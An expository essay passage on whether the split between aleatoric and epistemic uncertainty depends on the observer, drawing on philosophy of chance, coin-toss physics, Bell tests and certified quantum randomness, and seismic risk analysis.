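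Dawid also works in the other direction, starting with forecasts for individuals and requiring them to match the frequencies in every subset that someone could select using the forecaster's information. As the previous section described, forecasts that pass all these checks must converge. But a forecaster could change the forecasts for Sam and any finite number of other people and still pass, so the checks do not determine Sam's risk. Dawid advises judging forecasters by outcomes rather than by how close they come to "objective" individual risks, because he thinks no such risks exist.

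### Popper's propensities

Karl Popper thought that single events have probabilities of their own. In 1959 he asked his readers to imagine a long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The frequency of sixes in the series is still ¼, but the probability of a six on each throw of the fair die is surely 1/6.

A frequentist can reply that the fair throws belong in a different series. Popper answered that the only reason to move them is how they are produced, so the probability must belong to the physical arrangement that produces the throw. He called this kind of probability a *propensity*. Dawid compares it to arsenic's propensity to kill people, which arsenic has even if nobody swallows it.

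If propensities exist, the aleatoric part of the uncertainty describes the apparatus. But someone still has to choose which features of the apparatus count. "A coin tossed by a thumb" and "a coin tossed by a thumb at 38 turns a second" may describe the same toss but give different propensities, much as Sam belongs to several groups. Some propensity theorists avoid the choice by including the whole state of the world at the time. That gives the toss a single propensity, but we could never estimate it from frequencies because the state never recurs.

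### How chance guides credence

The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), started from what chance does to reasonable belief and left open what chance is. His *Principal Principle* is

C(A | X & E) = x

Here C is any reasonable set of credences for an agent that has not yet seen any evidence. A is the event, such as heads at noon. X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time is x. E is any other evidence that is compatible with X and *admissible* at that time. Evidence is admissible if it affects credence about A only by affecting credence about A's chance.

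Suppose someone is sure that the chance of heads at noon is 50%. She then learns that the coin's weight is off-centre and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses. If she is still sure about the chance, Lewis thinks her credence in heads should stay at 50%, because the record of past tosses is relevant only as evidence about the chance. If a witness then tells her how the coin landed, she should believe the witness, even though the chance just before noon was 50%. Lewis calls such evidence inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly.

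Lewis had no full definition of admissibility, but he suggested that information is generally admissible if it is about history up to the time in question or about how chances depend on history.

An agent who is unsure of the chance should average the possible values, weighted by its credence in each. In Lewis's example, an agent gives 27% credence to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35% and 51% to its being 80%. Its credence in heads should therefore be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 62%. If the latent variable Z is the chance, about 85% of the variance in the outcome is aleatoric and the other 15% comes from not knowing the chance.

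This would solve the problem of choosing Z. An analyst who believes in chances does not pick a latent variable for convenience, because Z has to be the chance. It also deals with the case of the coin under the hand, because Lewis's chances change with time. Someone who enters a maze at 11:00 and chooses each turning by a coin toss may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 bad luck may have reduced the chance to 26%, and once she reaches the centre it stays at 100%. Past events no longer have any chance of having gone differently, so a coin that has landed has a chance of heads of either 0 or 1. Uncertainty about the coin therefore changes from aleatoric to epistemic when it lands, for every observer.

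Lewis's account still includes an idealised observer. Lewis derived from his principle that the chance of an event equals the credence any reasonable agent would have after learning the complete history of the world so far and how chances depend on it. So the split that he treats as a fact is also the split for an observer who knows everything about the past and has no direct information about the future.

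### Chance in a deterministic world

If the laws of nature are deterministic, that observer can work out how every toss will land. Lewis concluded that determinism leaves no chances except 0 and 1, and that reconciling it with a 50% chance of heads "can't be done". But he thought real coin tosses probably do involve chance, because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds that form and break at random.

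Jonathan Schaffer gave fuller arguments for Lewis's conclusion in 2007. *Deterministic Chance* (Glynn 2010) sets them out in order to answer them. One uses the Principal Principle. History and the laws are both admissible evidence, and in a deterministic world they together entail whether the coin will land heads. A reasonable agent who knew them would have a credence of 1 or 0, so the chance must also be 1 or 0. Another argument is that if an event has some chance of happening, it should happen in some possible world with the same laws and history, but deterministic laws allow a given history only one continuation. Schaffer also held that chances must follow from the laws together with history, and only chances of 0 and 1 follow from deterministic laws.

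If Schaffer is right and the world is deterministic, all uncertainty about a coin is epistemic, even while it is in the air.

Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, thinks that some good science is impossible to understand if probability in a deterministic world only measures ignorance. Newton's laws allow arrangements of molecules in which an ice cube in warm water grows while the water gets warmer. Physicists explain why nobody sees this by saying that such arrangements are extremely improbable. It is hard to see how somebody's ignorance could explain why the ice melts. It also looks like a law that ice melts in warm water, and laws do not depend on anyone's degree of belief. Loewer calls this problem the paradox of deterministic probabilities.

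Loewer's solution adapts Lewis's own theory, in which the laws are the theorems of whichever description of the world best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit with what happens. Adding a probability distribution over the universe's initial states to Newton's laws makes the description slightly more complicated but far more informative. Loewer argues that the distribution therefore belongs in the best description, and that the probabilities it gives for melting ice are chances.

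Glynn appeals to the laws of other sciences. If two pea plants each carry both versions of the gene for shape and both versions of the gene for colour, then under Mendel's laws each of their offspring has a 0.25 chance of having two matching copies of each gene. Biologists can use this law whether or not the underlying physics is deterministic. For Glynn, a chance is relative to a level of description. The offspring's chance is 0.25 at the level of genetics and 0 or 1 at the level of particles, and these values are compatible in the same way that an event can have different chances at different times.

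Glynn's reply seems to remove the contradiction, but it does not restore a single split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The geneticist's variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, all of which is aleatoric at the level of genetics and none of which is at the level of particles. Neither answer is a matter of opinion, but someone has to specify the level first, which is close to saying that the split is observer-relative. Defenders of deterministic chance may therefore be right that such chances are objective without having shown that there is only one correct split.

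### Why people agree about coins

The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a coin-tossing machine. Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reported that the coin always landed the same way if the machine launched it exactly the same way. Human tosses vary because people cannot repeat a launch that precisely.

In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an idealised coin that turns over without wobbling. If it leaves the hand at upward speed u and the tosser catches it at the same height, it spends 2u/g seconds in the air, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Multiplying this time by the number of full turns per second gives the total number of turns. A coin that starts heads up lands heads up if that total differs from a whole number by less than a quarter.

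Take a toss that lasts exactly half a second. At 38 turns a second the coin turns over 19 times and lands heads. At 39 it makes 19½ turns and lands tails. Spins between 37.5 and 38.5 give heads, those between 38.5 and 39.5 give tails, and the bands go on alternating. Two observers who disagree about the most likely spin might have bell-shaped credences around 38 and 39. Their probabilities of heads depend on how spread out those credences are:

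| Standard deviation of the credences (turns per second) | Heads, if centred on 38 | Heads, if centred on 39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

With a standard deviation of 2, only about 5% of the spin itself, the disagreement has practically vanished, because each observer's credences cover many bands and give the heads bands almost the same total as the tails bands. The exact shape of the credences hardly matters, so mathematicians call this the *method of arbitrary functions*, which goes back to Henri Poincaré. The bands become narrower as tosses get longer, so less uncertainty about the spin is enough to produce this agreement. Math Tourist's *Coin Toss Randomness* (2021) recounts Keller's result that at high speeds, launches that give heads and launches that give tails take up equal shares.

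The method needs the credences to be fairly smooth. Someone who was sure that the tosser always hits the heads bands would give heads a probability of 1, however wide a range of spins she considered possible. The engineer who set the machine also has credences that aren't smooth, and has good reason for them.

The method does more than treat all launches as equally likely, as a toy system in Robertson and Franklin (2024), *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, shows. A ball repeatedly moves to a new position by a fixed rule, which tends to drive it towards the two ends of its track. An observer's credences about the ball's position soon become U-shaped, with most of the probability near the ends, whether they started flat or bell-shaped. If the starting position is uncertain by a nanometre, then after only 32 moves the ball is more likely to be in one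 zone near the end than in another zone twice as large. So equal probabilities for equal lengths would be a poor guide to its later position, even for an observer who started with them.

The two observers in the table agree about the odds, but this does not make their uncertainty aleatoric. If Z is the spin, each of them would know the result on learning Z, so all of their uncertainty is epistemic. The method explains why so many people arrive at 50%, but it does not change how much of their uncertainty is epistemic and how much is aleatoric.

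### 350,757 coin flips

Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended the physics to include the wobble of real coins and predicted that a coin will land on the side it started on about 51% of the time. If an arrow stuck out of the face that starts upwards, it would point up half the time and down half the time in a perfect toss. In a wobbly toss, the arrow follows a circle that usually lies more on the upward side, so the starting face spends more of the flight on top (Bayesian Spectacles, *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On*, 2026).

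For a fast-spinning coin caught in the air, the geometry gives

P(same side) = ½ + (1/π) arcsin(tan² δ)

where δ is the angle by which the axis of the toss tips out of the plane of the coin. A perfect toss has δ = 0 and a probability of ½. A tilt of 10° gives 51%. At 45° the coin never turns over at all, although it may look as if it does. The formula leaves out the speed and the spin because their effects average out, as in the table. The tilt does not average out in the same way, so the three had to measure it, using high-speed film of 27 flips and coins with ribbons attached.

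Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, tested the prediction by having 48 people toss 44 kinds of coin. They filmed themselves tossing in runs of about 100, catching the coin in the hand and starting each toss with the side that had just landed up. Of 350,757 flips, 178,079 landed on the starting side, which is 50.8%, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. Assuming the flips were independent, this is about nine standard errors above 50%. Heads came up 50.0% of the time.

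The tossers knew what the study was about, so the researchers could not completely rule out that some tossers influenced the results. They thought this unlikely, given the videos and the close match with the prediction. When they left out the four people with the largest bias, the figure fell only to 50.6%.

The 50.8% same-side rate depends on the tosser, not the coin. The researchers found that different kinds of coin landed heads practically equally often, and the same-side bias favours heads and tails alike. Individual tossers' same-side rates, however, ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. Some of this spread is noise, but the estimated standard deviation between people was still 1.6 percentage points. By the formula above, a rate of 60.1% would need a tilt of about 29°. The estimated same-side rate also fell as people tossed more, from 51.5% at the start to almost 50% after roughly 10,000 flips.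 Practice may have made their tosses less wobbly, though the researchers could not rule out fatigue or boredom.

So coins have Sam's problem too. The next toss belongs to the 350,757 flips, to one person's flips, and to that person's flips when tired, and each group has its own frequency. The probability also depends on what the observer sees. Someone who sees which side starts up can give that side 50.8%, while someone who doesn't can only give heads 50%, and both will be well calibrated over the same flips. For coins, these choices make little practical difference. Knowing who is tossing would remove only about 0.1% of the variance, while knowing the exact launch would remove nearly all of it.

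### Myrvold's epistemic chances

In *Beyond Chance and Credence*, Wayne Myrvold (2021) argues that physics needs a concept of probability between chance and credence, which he called *epistemic chance* in an earlier paper, *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* (2010). An epistemic chance combines the credences of an agent who doesn't know the exact starting conditions with physical dynamics that make almost all reasonable credences lead to the same probabilities. The 50% probability of heads in an ordinary coin toss is an example. If the toss is deterministic, this isn't a chance in Lewis's sense, because someone who knew the whole history wouldn't use it. But it is more than one person's credence, because anyone who disagreed would need a very precise or very odd opinion about the launch.

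Two observers who agree on a wobbling coin's tilt will agree on the probability that it lands on the side it started on, whatever they think about its speed. If they disagree about the tilt, they cannot settle the disagreement from the dynamics alone and will have to film some tosses or count results. Myrvold's concept therefore seems to fit the probability for a given tilt better than it fits the overall 50.8%, which is an average over a particular group of people.

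The main objection concerns the credences that the method takes as input. De Canson's *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions* distinguishes several senses of objective probability and argues that the method does not show that dynamics make probabilities objective in any of them. It is natural to question the smoothness condition, because de Finetti's coherence requirement permits somebody to be sure that every launch falls in a heads band, and nothing in the dynamics makes that opinion unreasonable. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, accepts that the method needs some probabilities to start from, takes them from reasonable initial credences, and adds what he considers weak assumptions about what is reasonable. Others have tried to do without credences altogether, which Myrvold compares to getting soup from a stone.

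Robertson and Franklin admire Myrvold's account but would prefer to call its probabilities "objectified credences", because they come from credences. The name matters for the split because "chance" suggests that the uncertainty about an ordinary toss is aleatoric, yet someone who learned the launch conditions would no longer be uncertain. Myrvold's account does establish that the odds are the same for a very large class of observers, namely those with smooth credences who cannot measure the launch to within a fraction of a turn per second. Nobody in that class can improve on 50% for a perfect toss by thinking harder, but an engineer with a good enough camera could measure the launch precisely enough to fall outside it.

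## Whether quantum physics supplies randomness for every observer

An engineer with a good enough camera can predict a coin toss, but no known equipment can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Two atoms of the same isotope may be alike in every way physicists can measure, yet one decays today and the other in a thousand years. This alone is weak evidence of chance because, as Jaynes pointed out, physicists may not have found the cause. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test for causes without guessing what they are. He proved that a very broad class of them would limit certain correlations, and experiments have since measured correlations above that limit.

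### How a Bell test works

A source emits two *entangled* photons, which quantum mechanics can fully describe only as a pair. One photon travels to a station called Alice and the other to a station called Bob. While the photons are in flight, each station randomly sets its polariser to one of two angles, a or a′ for Alice and b or b′ for Bob. Each photon then gives one of two results, written +1 and −1.

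After many pairs, the experimenters compare the two records. For each combination of angles they calculate E, the average product of the two results. E is 1 if the results always match, −1 if they never match and 0 if they match half the time. The version of the test that Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt proposed in 1969, known as CHSH, combines the four averages:

S = |E(a, b) + E(a, b′)| + |E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)|

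Suppose that each pair leaves the source with properties that fix the result for every angle, and that nothing at one station affects the other. Call the four fixed results A, A′, B and B′. If B and B′ are equal, B + B′ is 2 or −2 and B − B′ is 0. If they differ, B + B′ is 0 and B − B′ is 2 or −2. Multiplying by A or A′ can only change the sign, so |A(B + B′)| + |A′(B − B′)| is exactly 2 for every pair. Averaging over many pairs cannot raise this sum, so S is at most 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) shows that the limit also holds if the properties fix only the probabilities of the results, as long as those probabilities don't depend on what happens at the other station.

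Quantum mechanics predicts that E is the cosine of twice the angle between the polarisers. If Alice uses 0° and 45° and Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°, three of the averages are 0.707 and the fourth is −0.707. S is then 2.828, the highest value quantum mechanics allows.

Aaronson's *Bell inequality violation finally done right* presents the same limit as a cooperative game. In terms of the angles above, the players win if their results match, unless they get a′ and b′, when they win if their results differ. Players who can only agree on a strategy beforehand win at most 75% of the time, but players who share entangled photons can win 85% of the time.

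Every experiment before 2015 left open at least one of two loopholes. A signal might have passed between the stations, or the detectors might have missed photons selectively. A 1998 experiment that measured S as 2.73 closed the first by placing the stations 400 metres apart and finishing each measurement before light could travel between them, but did not fully close the second. In 2015 three teams closed both at once. One used electrons in two diamonds and measured S as 2.42 ± 0.20 in 245 trials. Another tested a related limit with photons and calculated that local causes had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³¹ of producing such an extreme result.

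### What the result rules out

These experiments show that at least one of the following assumptions is false:

1. Each measurement has a single result.
2. The choice of angles is statistically independent of the properties with which the photons leave the source.
3. No influence travels faster than light or backwards in time.
4. If two events are correlated and neither causes the other, something in their common past explains the correlation.

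Determinism is not one of the four assumptions, so giving it up doesn't by itself resolve the conflict. Someone who believes the results are a matter of chance must still reject one of the four, usually the last. The experiments rule out only hidden causes that respect all four assumptions, so other hidden causes remain possible, as Bell stressed.

*Superdeterminism* rejects the second assumption by supposing that some past cause determines both the choice of angles and the results. Experimenters have tried to make this implausible by using light from distant quasars to set the angles. One of the 2015 teams combined other sources of random bits with digits of π and data from *Monty Python and the Holy Grail*. No such precaution can rule out a past cause shared by the quasars, the film and the photons. Shimony, Horne and Clauser argued that this kind of scepticism would undermine almost any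 experiment. In a drug trial, for example, researchers must assume that the coin tosses assigning patients to groups are unrelated to the patients' health.

In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, Jaynes rejected Bell's reasoning for a different reason, arguing that Bell had confused logical with physical dependence. Bell required that, given the photons' shared properties, learning Bob's result should not change the probability of Alice's. Jaynes replied that learning the second draw from an urn changes the probability of the first, although the second draw cannot have influenced the first. That is true for someone who doesn't know the urn's complete state, but if we already know the order in which the balls will come out, learning the second draw tells us nothing new about the first. Bell's condition also takes the complete state as given. Jaynes's objection also fails against the argument from fixed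 results, which uses no conditional probabilities.

### Certifying randomness against Eve

Suppose an eavesdropper, Eve, had a list that correctly predicted every result for every combination of angles. Since S is above 2, Alice's listed result would have to depend on Bob's angle in some trials, or Bob's on Alice's. Someone at the affected station who had the list could therefore learn something about the distant angle faster than light could carry the information. If such signals are impossible, nobody can have the list, but this leaves open whether the facts on it exist.

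Cryptographers measure unpredictability by *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the best guess is right. A toss that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits but a min-entropy of only 0.152 bits, because Eve can always guess heads. A certificate of randomness is a lower bound on min-entropy, given what Eve may know and do, so even the strongest evidence of quantum randomness includes assumptions about an observer.

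*Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem* (Pironio, 2009) reported the first experiment of this kind, which produced 42 certified bits in about a month. *Experimentally Generated Randomness Certified by the Impossibility of Superluminal Signals* (Bierhorst, Knill and colleagues, 2018) reported 1,024 bits from about 55 million trials, run in at most ten minutes. The bits were uniform to within 10⁻¹², so even the best test would barely distinguish them from perfect coin tosses. In this analysis, Eve may have any classical information that existed before the experiment, but she must be physically isolated from the devices while it runs.

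The team also used about 110 million random bits to choose the angles. These bits could come from a public source, so the experiment can use randomness that everyone can see to produce random bits that only its owner can see. By 2024 the method was reliable enough for a public service. In *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) report that their service produced 512 certified bits on 7,434 of its first 7,454 attempts.

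A customer who rents a quantum computer over the internet cannot check that its parts are far enough apart for a Bell test. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, tested how fast the computer answered instead. They sent random quantum programs to a machine that stores 56 quantum bits in trapped ions, and required a 56-bit answer to each within 2.2 seconds on average. If the machine runs a program as asked, its answer is random, but some answers are likelier than others. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one program, so fast answers skewed towards the likelier ones probably came from a quantum computer.

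The machine gave 30,010 valid answers. The team used supercomputers to score 1,522 of them on a scale where perfect answers get about 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Together they scored 0.32, just above the required 0.3.

| | Bierhorst and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Certified randomness | 1,024 bits | 71,313 bits |
| Permitted error | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ |
| What limits Eve | The impossibility of faster-than-light signals | Computing power no more than four times Frontier's, and a restricted set of strategies |
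| Other main assumption | The choice of angles is independent of the devices and of Eve's information | No practical shortcut exists for simulating the programs |
| Who may control the quantum device | The user, at two separated stations | Someone the user does not trust |

The amount of certified randomness in the ion experiment depends heavily on how powerful the adversary is assumed to be, even though the ions' behavior is the same under every assumption. Against an adversary only as powerful as Frontier, the certified randomness is 12% of the length of the raw answers. It falls to 4% against an adversary with four times Frontier's power, and rounds to zero at six times.

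The limit on computing power has to hold only while the experiment runs, so a faster computer built later wouldn't help Eve. In *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*, Liu, Niroula and colleagues (2025) withheld part of each program until just before the measurement, which reduced the time available for faking an answer to about 30 milliseconds.

*Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* (2025) argues against trusting certificates based on claims that a quantum computer has outperformed classical ones, partly because such claims extrapolate from small programs to large ones. This objection seems less serious for the ion experiment, because the team scored answers to the full-sized programs directly. The paper's concern that an adversary could fake the quantum advantage is harder to dismiss, since nobody has proved a classical shortcut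 impossible. The Bell certificate does not need to assume that no such shortcut exists.

### One photon under four interpretations

A photon that meets a half-silvered mirror has a 50% probability of passing through and a 50% probability of being reflected. Physicists agree on these numbers, but they disagree about what kind of uncertainty this 1 bit represents, because they interpret quantum mechanics differently.

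In *objective collapse* theories, the laws of nature involve chance. Someone who knew all the laws and the whole history of the world up to the event would still give each path a probability of 50%. The whole bit of uncertainty is therefore aleatoric for every observer who has no information from after the event. This interpretation best fits Lewis's account of chance.

Bohmian mechanics is deterministic. Particles always have exact positions, and the complete physical state, including positions that nobody knows, determines the photon's path. Extending the theory from particles such as electrons to light takes extra work, but the point about probability is the same. The bit is therefore entirely epistemic, yet nobody can reduce it. Like the coin at the bottom of the sea, the photon has a definite state that is out of reach, though here the obstacle is a general limit on what observers can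 learn. The theory agrees with the Bell tests because it rejects the third assumption and lets distant particles influence one another instantly. Observers cannot use these influences to send signals as long as they don't know the positions more precisely than quantum probabilities allow.

Under the *many-worlds* interpretation, both results occur, in different branches of the world. Someone who knows the quantum state knows this beforehand, so it is hard to say what she is uncertain about. *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* discusses the physicist Lev Vaidman's answer, in which an experimenter takes a sleeping pill and wakes in one of two rooms, depending on the photon's path. Before she opens her eyes, she doesn't know which branch she is in. This uncertainty is epistemic, but it concerns her own place in the world and arises only after the measurement. Defenders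 must also explain why her credence should match the quantum probabilities, since she would have a successor in each room even if the mirror reflected only a tenth of the light.

QBism, which the physicist Christopher Fuchs helped develop, treats a quantum state as one agent's credences about its future experiences. Two agents may assign different states to the same photon without either being wrong. A QBist can still divide uncertainty in de Finetti's way, by asking how much would remain after many similar measurements. But QBists don't think that a hidden fact determines the photon's path in advance. They agree with Jaynes that all probabilities are credences, but not that physicists should expect to find a cause for the path.

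Haußmann and colleagues argue that treating the split as relative to a model "has clear limits" in fundamental physics, because no richer model would remove the randomness of radioactive decay. The usual formulas don't separate this randomness from noise that a richer model could explain, and count both as aleatoric.

Their argument is limited to standard quantum mechanics. Bohmian mechanics restores determinism, but it does not offer better predictions. Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner proved that, if experimenters can choose their measurements freely, any theory with sharper predictions than quantum mechanics must let the measurement setting at one station affect the outcome probabilities at the other. An observer who could use those predictions could send signals faster than light. The evidence for a limit on what any observer can predict is therefore stronger than the evidence that the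 unpredictable part is chance.

### How much everyday uncertainty is quantum

Quantum uncertainty can affect large objects if collisions amplify it. Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculate that two billiard balls a metre apart have an unavoidable uncertainty of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres in how squarely they will hit. Each collision multiplies this uncertainty by about 70, so after 8 collisions it is as large as a ball's radius and affects which ball hits which. Reaching that point takes 25 collisions for bumper cars and less than one for molecules in air or water. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that every successful practical use of probability has a quantum origin.

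Their estimate for coins is less convincing. They trace the randomness of a toss to molecular noise in the nerves, which shifts the timing of a hand movement by about a millisecond, and calculate that this changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn. But their figures imply a coin that spins more than 600 times a second. At the 38 turns a second used in the earlier example, the same timing error changes the rotation by only about 0.03 turns. Noise in the nerves may also affect how hard the thumb pushes, which their estimate leaves out.

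The physicist Sean Carroll suggested the millionth digit of π as a counterexample, since people can bet on it although no quantum event determined it. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the randomness is in how somebody chose which digit to bet on. This may explain why the bet is fair, but a person who has never calculated the digit is uncertain about it no matter how somebody chose it.

Givental (2026) estimates in *Indeterminism and classical mechanics* that the path of a gas molecule loses its physical meaning after about 10⁻⁸ seconds, because a few dozen collisions amplify even an uncertainty of 10⁻³⁵ metres to the size of a molecule. Regular systems, such as a single planet orbiting a star, are largely unaffected because errors in them grow slowly.

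*Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) found that the random motion of molecules could be enough to make turbulent air, and so the weather, unpredictable. By its formula, this takes about 2 seconds for eddies 10 centimetres across and 4 minutes for eddies 100 metres across, and weaker noise would hardly delay it. The result comes from a simplified model, and nobody has confirmed the effect in real fluids. The noise in the model is thermal, so the weather's unpredictability would be quantum in origin only if Albrecht and Phillips are right that the random motion of molecules is.

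Even where quantum uncertainty would eventually make something unpredictable, it may be only a small part of people's uncertainty. A spectator who can judge how squarely the billiard balls will hit only to the nearest millimetre can predict only about one collision ahead. A better camera would help with the next few collisions, but no camera would help much beyond the eighth. For a coin toss, the quantum share of the uncertainty also depends on when someone makes the prediction. If noise in the nerves has a quantum origin, tomorrow's toss may be largely a matter of chance today, but once the coin is in the air, most of the remaining uncertainty is about a launch that has already happened.

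## How the split moves with information and the choice of model

Few forecasters come near the limits that quantum physics may set on prediction. How much they attribute to chance depends mostly on what they have measured and which models they are willing to use.

Suppose tomorrow's river level at a town, in decimetres, is the sum of two independent contributions, one from rain in the hills with a variance of 4 and one from wind with a variance of 1. Two observers have watched the river for decades and know how often each level occurs, but only one has a rain gauge in the hills. The observer without the gauge is left with a variance of 4 + 1 = 5 and attributes all of it to chance. The observer with the gauge knows the rain's contribution, so only the wind's variance of 1 remains.

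On average, extra information cannot increase the part that remains. If X is what both observers know and W is what only the better-informed one knows, then

E[Var(Y | X, W)] ≤ E[Var(Y | X)]

The difference between the two sides is E[Var(E[Y | X, W] | X)], the average variance of the better-informed observer's predictions across cases that look identical to the other observer. A variance cannot be negative, so the inequality always holds. For the river, the difference is 4. Entropy obeys the same inequality, and if both causes follow bell curves, the gauge reduces the entropy by ½ log₂ 5, or about 1.16 bits.

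We can use the inequality to rank two observers only if one of them knows everything the other knows. Someone who measures the wind but not the rain is left with a variance of 4. If she and the owner of the rain gauge shared their measurements, the remaining variance would be zero.

An observer without a gauge may still know that rain in the hills matters. She can then call 4 of her 5 units of variance epistemic, although her forecast is the same as that of a neighbour who has never thought about the hills. This is the problem of choosing Z again. The inequality compares the uncertainty that would remain under different states of information, but it does not determine which state an observer should use to split her present uncertainty.

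More information lowers aleatoric uncertainty on average, but it can raise it in a particular case. Heiss and colleagues give the example of a 1,000-square-foot apartment listed for $10 million. From the size and price alone, it almost certainly won't sell. If the listing adds that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue, the probability of a sale may rise to about 50%, which increases the aleatoric part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of such listings are penthouses of this kind, that half of these sell, and that none of the others do. Without the location, the variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for every listing. With it, the variance is 0.25 for the penthouses and zero for the rest, an average of 0.005. Learning the location roughly halves the average variance but makes the variance for the penthouses about 25 times larger.

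Extra features can also make a model harder to learn. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that adding features reduces aleatoric uncertainty and increases epistemic uncertainty, but a good enough feature reduces both. Suppose the river observers have records of only ten days and fit a straight-line formula by least squares. Averaged over those days, the epistemic variance is the noise variance multiplied by the number of fitted quantities and divided by the number of days. An observer with no features fits only the mean level and has an epistemic variance of 5 × 1/10 = 0.5. Adding a useless feature, such as the day's lottery number, raises this to 5 × 2/10 = 1. Adding the rainfall instead reduces the noise variance from 5 to 1, which lowers the epistemic variance to 1 × 2/10 = 0.2.

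New data can sometimes be counted either as extra features or as extra observations. Heiss and colleagues consider a hospital that measures its patients repeatedly. More frequent measurements add features and reduce the aleatoric part if each patient counts as one observation, but they add observations and reduce the epistemic part if each measurement counts as one.

### How risk engineers draw the line

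Engineers who assess dams, reactors and buildings have debated the distinction for longer than machine-learning researchers have. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty aleatory (the engineers' usual word for aleatoric) if the modeler sees no way to reduce it, either by gathering more data or by refining the model. They think the labels are useful for showing which uncertainties someone might reduce. In a passage that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, they add that the labels are unambiguous only within a particular model, and that the same uncertainty may be aleatory in one model and epistemic in another.

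This definition is practical, but it would make the uncertainty about the coin at the bottom of the sea aleatoric. Kirchhof and colleagues interpret the definition even more loosely, as a way for practitioners to tell one another which uncertainties they *intend* to reduce. On that reading, cancelling a survey for lack of money could make epistemic uncertainty aleatoric, even though nobody's knowledge of the ground had changed.

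In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in probability elicitation with an example from hazardous waste management* (1996), Stephen Hora argued that whether uncertainty is labelled aleatory or epistemic depends on the purpose of the study, and that the physical properties of a quantity and the judgement of experts are not enough to determine the label. For example, a regulator writing rules for a whole country may treat differences between sites in how fast water seeps through the rock around buried waste as random variation. The operator of one site will treat the seepage rate there as a fixed number that nobody has measured yet.

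The regulator and the operator are asking different questions, one about a typical site and the other about a particular site, so Hora's claim does not make the split a free choice. Once the question is fixed, what each of them knows still determines how much is uncertain.

Some engineers put more weight on the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, complain that engineering calculations still often mix them, although they come from different sources and have "fundamentally different meanings". In their example of wind loads on a building, uncertainty about the wind itself is aleatory, while uncertainty about the engineer's model of it is epistemic because more records would improve the model. This is compatible with an observer-relative split, because the two categories can differ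 in meaning even if the observer affects which one an uncertainty belongs to. For example, someone designing a building to last 50 years has no forecast of the strongest gust it will face, but a crane operator deciding whether to work tomorrow has a forecast of tomorrow's gusts.

### Earthquakes under two models

Seismic hazard analysts estimate how likely the ground at a site is to shake harder than a given level in a year. In the 1990s an expert committee in the United States recommended that analysts rigorously separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A panel of the US National Research Council reviewed this advice in 1997 and concluded, in the chapter *Treatment of Uncertainty*, that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic.

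The panel's example was a site in the eastern United States, where little is known about the faults. An analyst can assume that earthquakes strike at random across the region, or model an uncertain number of faults with uncertain positions and stresses. The panel expected both models to give about the same average hazard and the same total uncertainty, but far more of that uncertainty would count as epistemic in the fault model.

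In a simplified version, one model gives the site a 1 in 1,000 chance of severe shaking each year. In the other, the analyst has 10% credence that a hidden fault creates a 1 in 100 chance of severe shaking each year, and 90% credence that there is no such fault and no chance of severe shaking.

| | Earthquakes strike at random | There may be a hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Mean annual probability | 0.1% | 0.1% |
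| Median annual probability | 0.1% | 0 |
| 95th percentile of the annual probability | 0.1% | 1% |
| Severe shaking at least once in 50 years | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Severe shaking at least once in 1,000 years | 63% | 10% |

The choice of model changes decisions based on the median or a high percentile, but not those based on the mean. The panel therefore objected that decisions based on percentiles depend on an "essentially arbitrary" choice of model. The last row suggests that the choice is arbitrary only because seismologists rarely have a long enough record. The models make very different predictions about long periods, so such a record would favour one of them.

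They do have records of smaller earthquakes from many places. They pool these records and fit a formula that predicts shaking mainly from an earthquake's magnitude and distance. Much of the remaining spread comes from differences between places. Soft soil, for example, amplifies the shaking in every earthquake. Under the *ergodic assumption*, analysts treat this spread between places as if it were variation over time at a single place, and so count it as chance.

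Anderson and Brune (1999), in *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis without the Ergodic Assumption*, argued that this overstates the aleatoric part and understates the epistemic part. The effects of the site and of the rock that the waves cross are repeatable, even if nobody has measured them yet. Their evidence was precariously balanced rocks near the San Andreas fault. If the shaking there varied by chance as much as the pooled records imply, past earthquakes would probably have toppled many of these rocks. Anderson and Brune insisted that data must determine the split between the two parts, a more optimistic view than the panel's.

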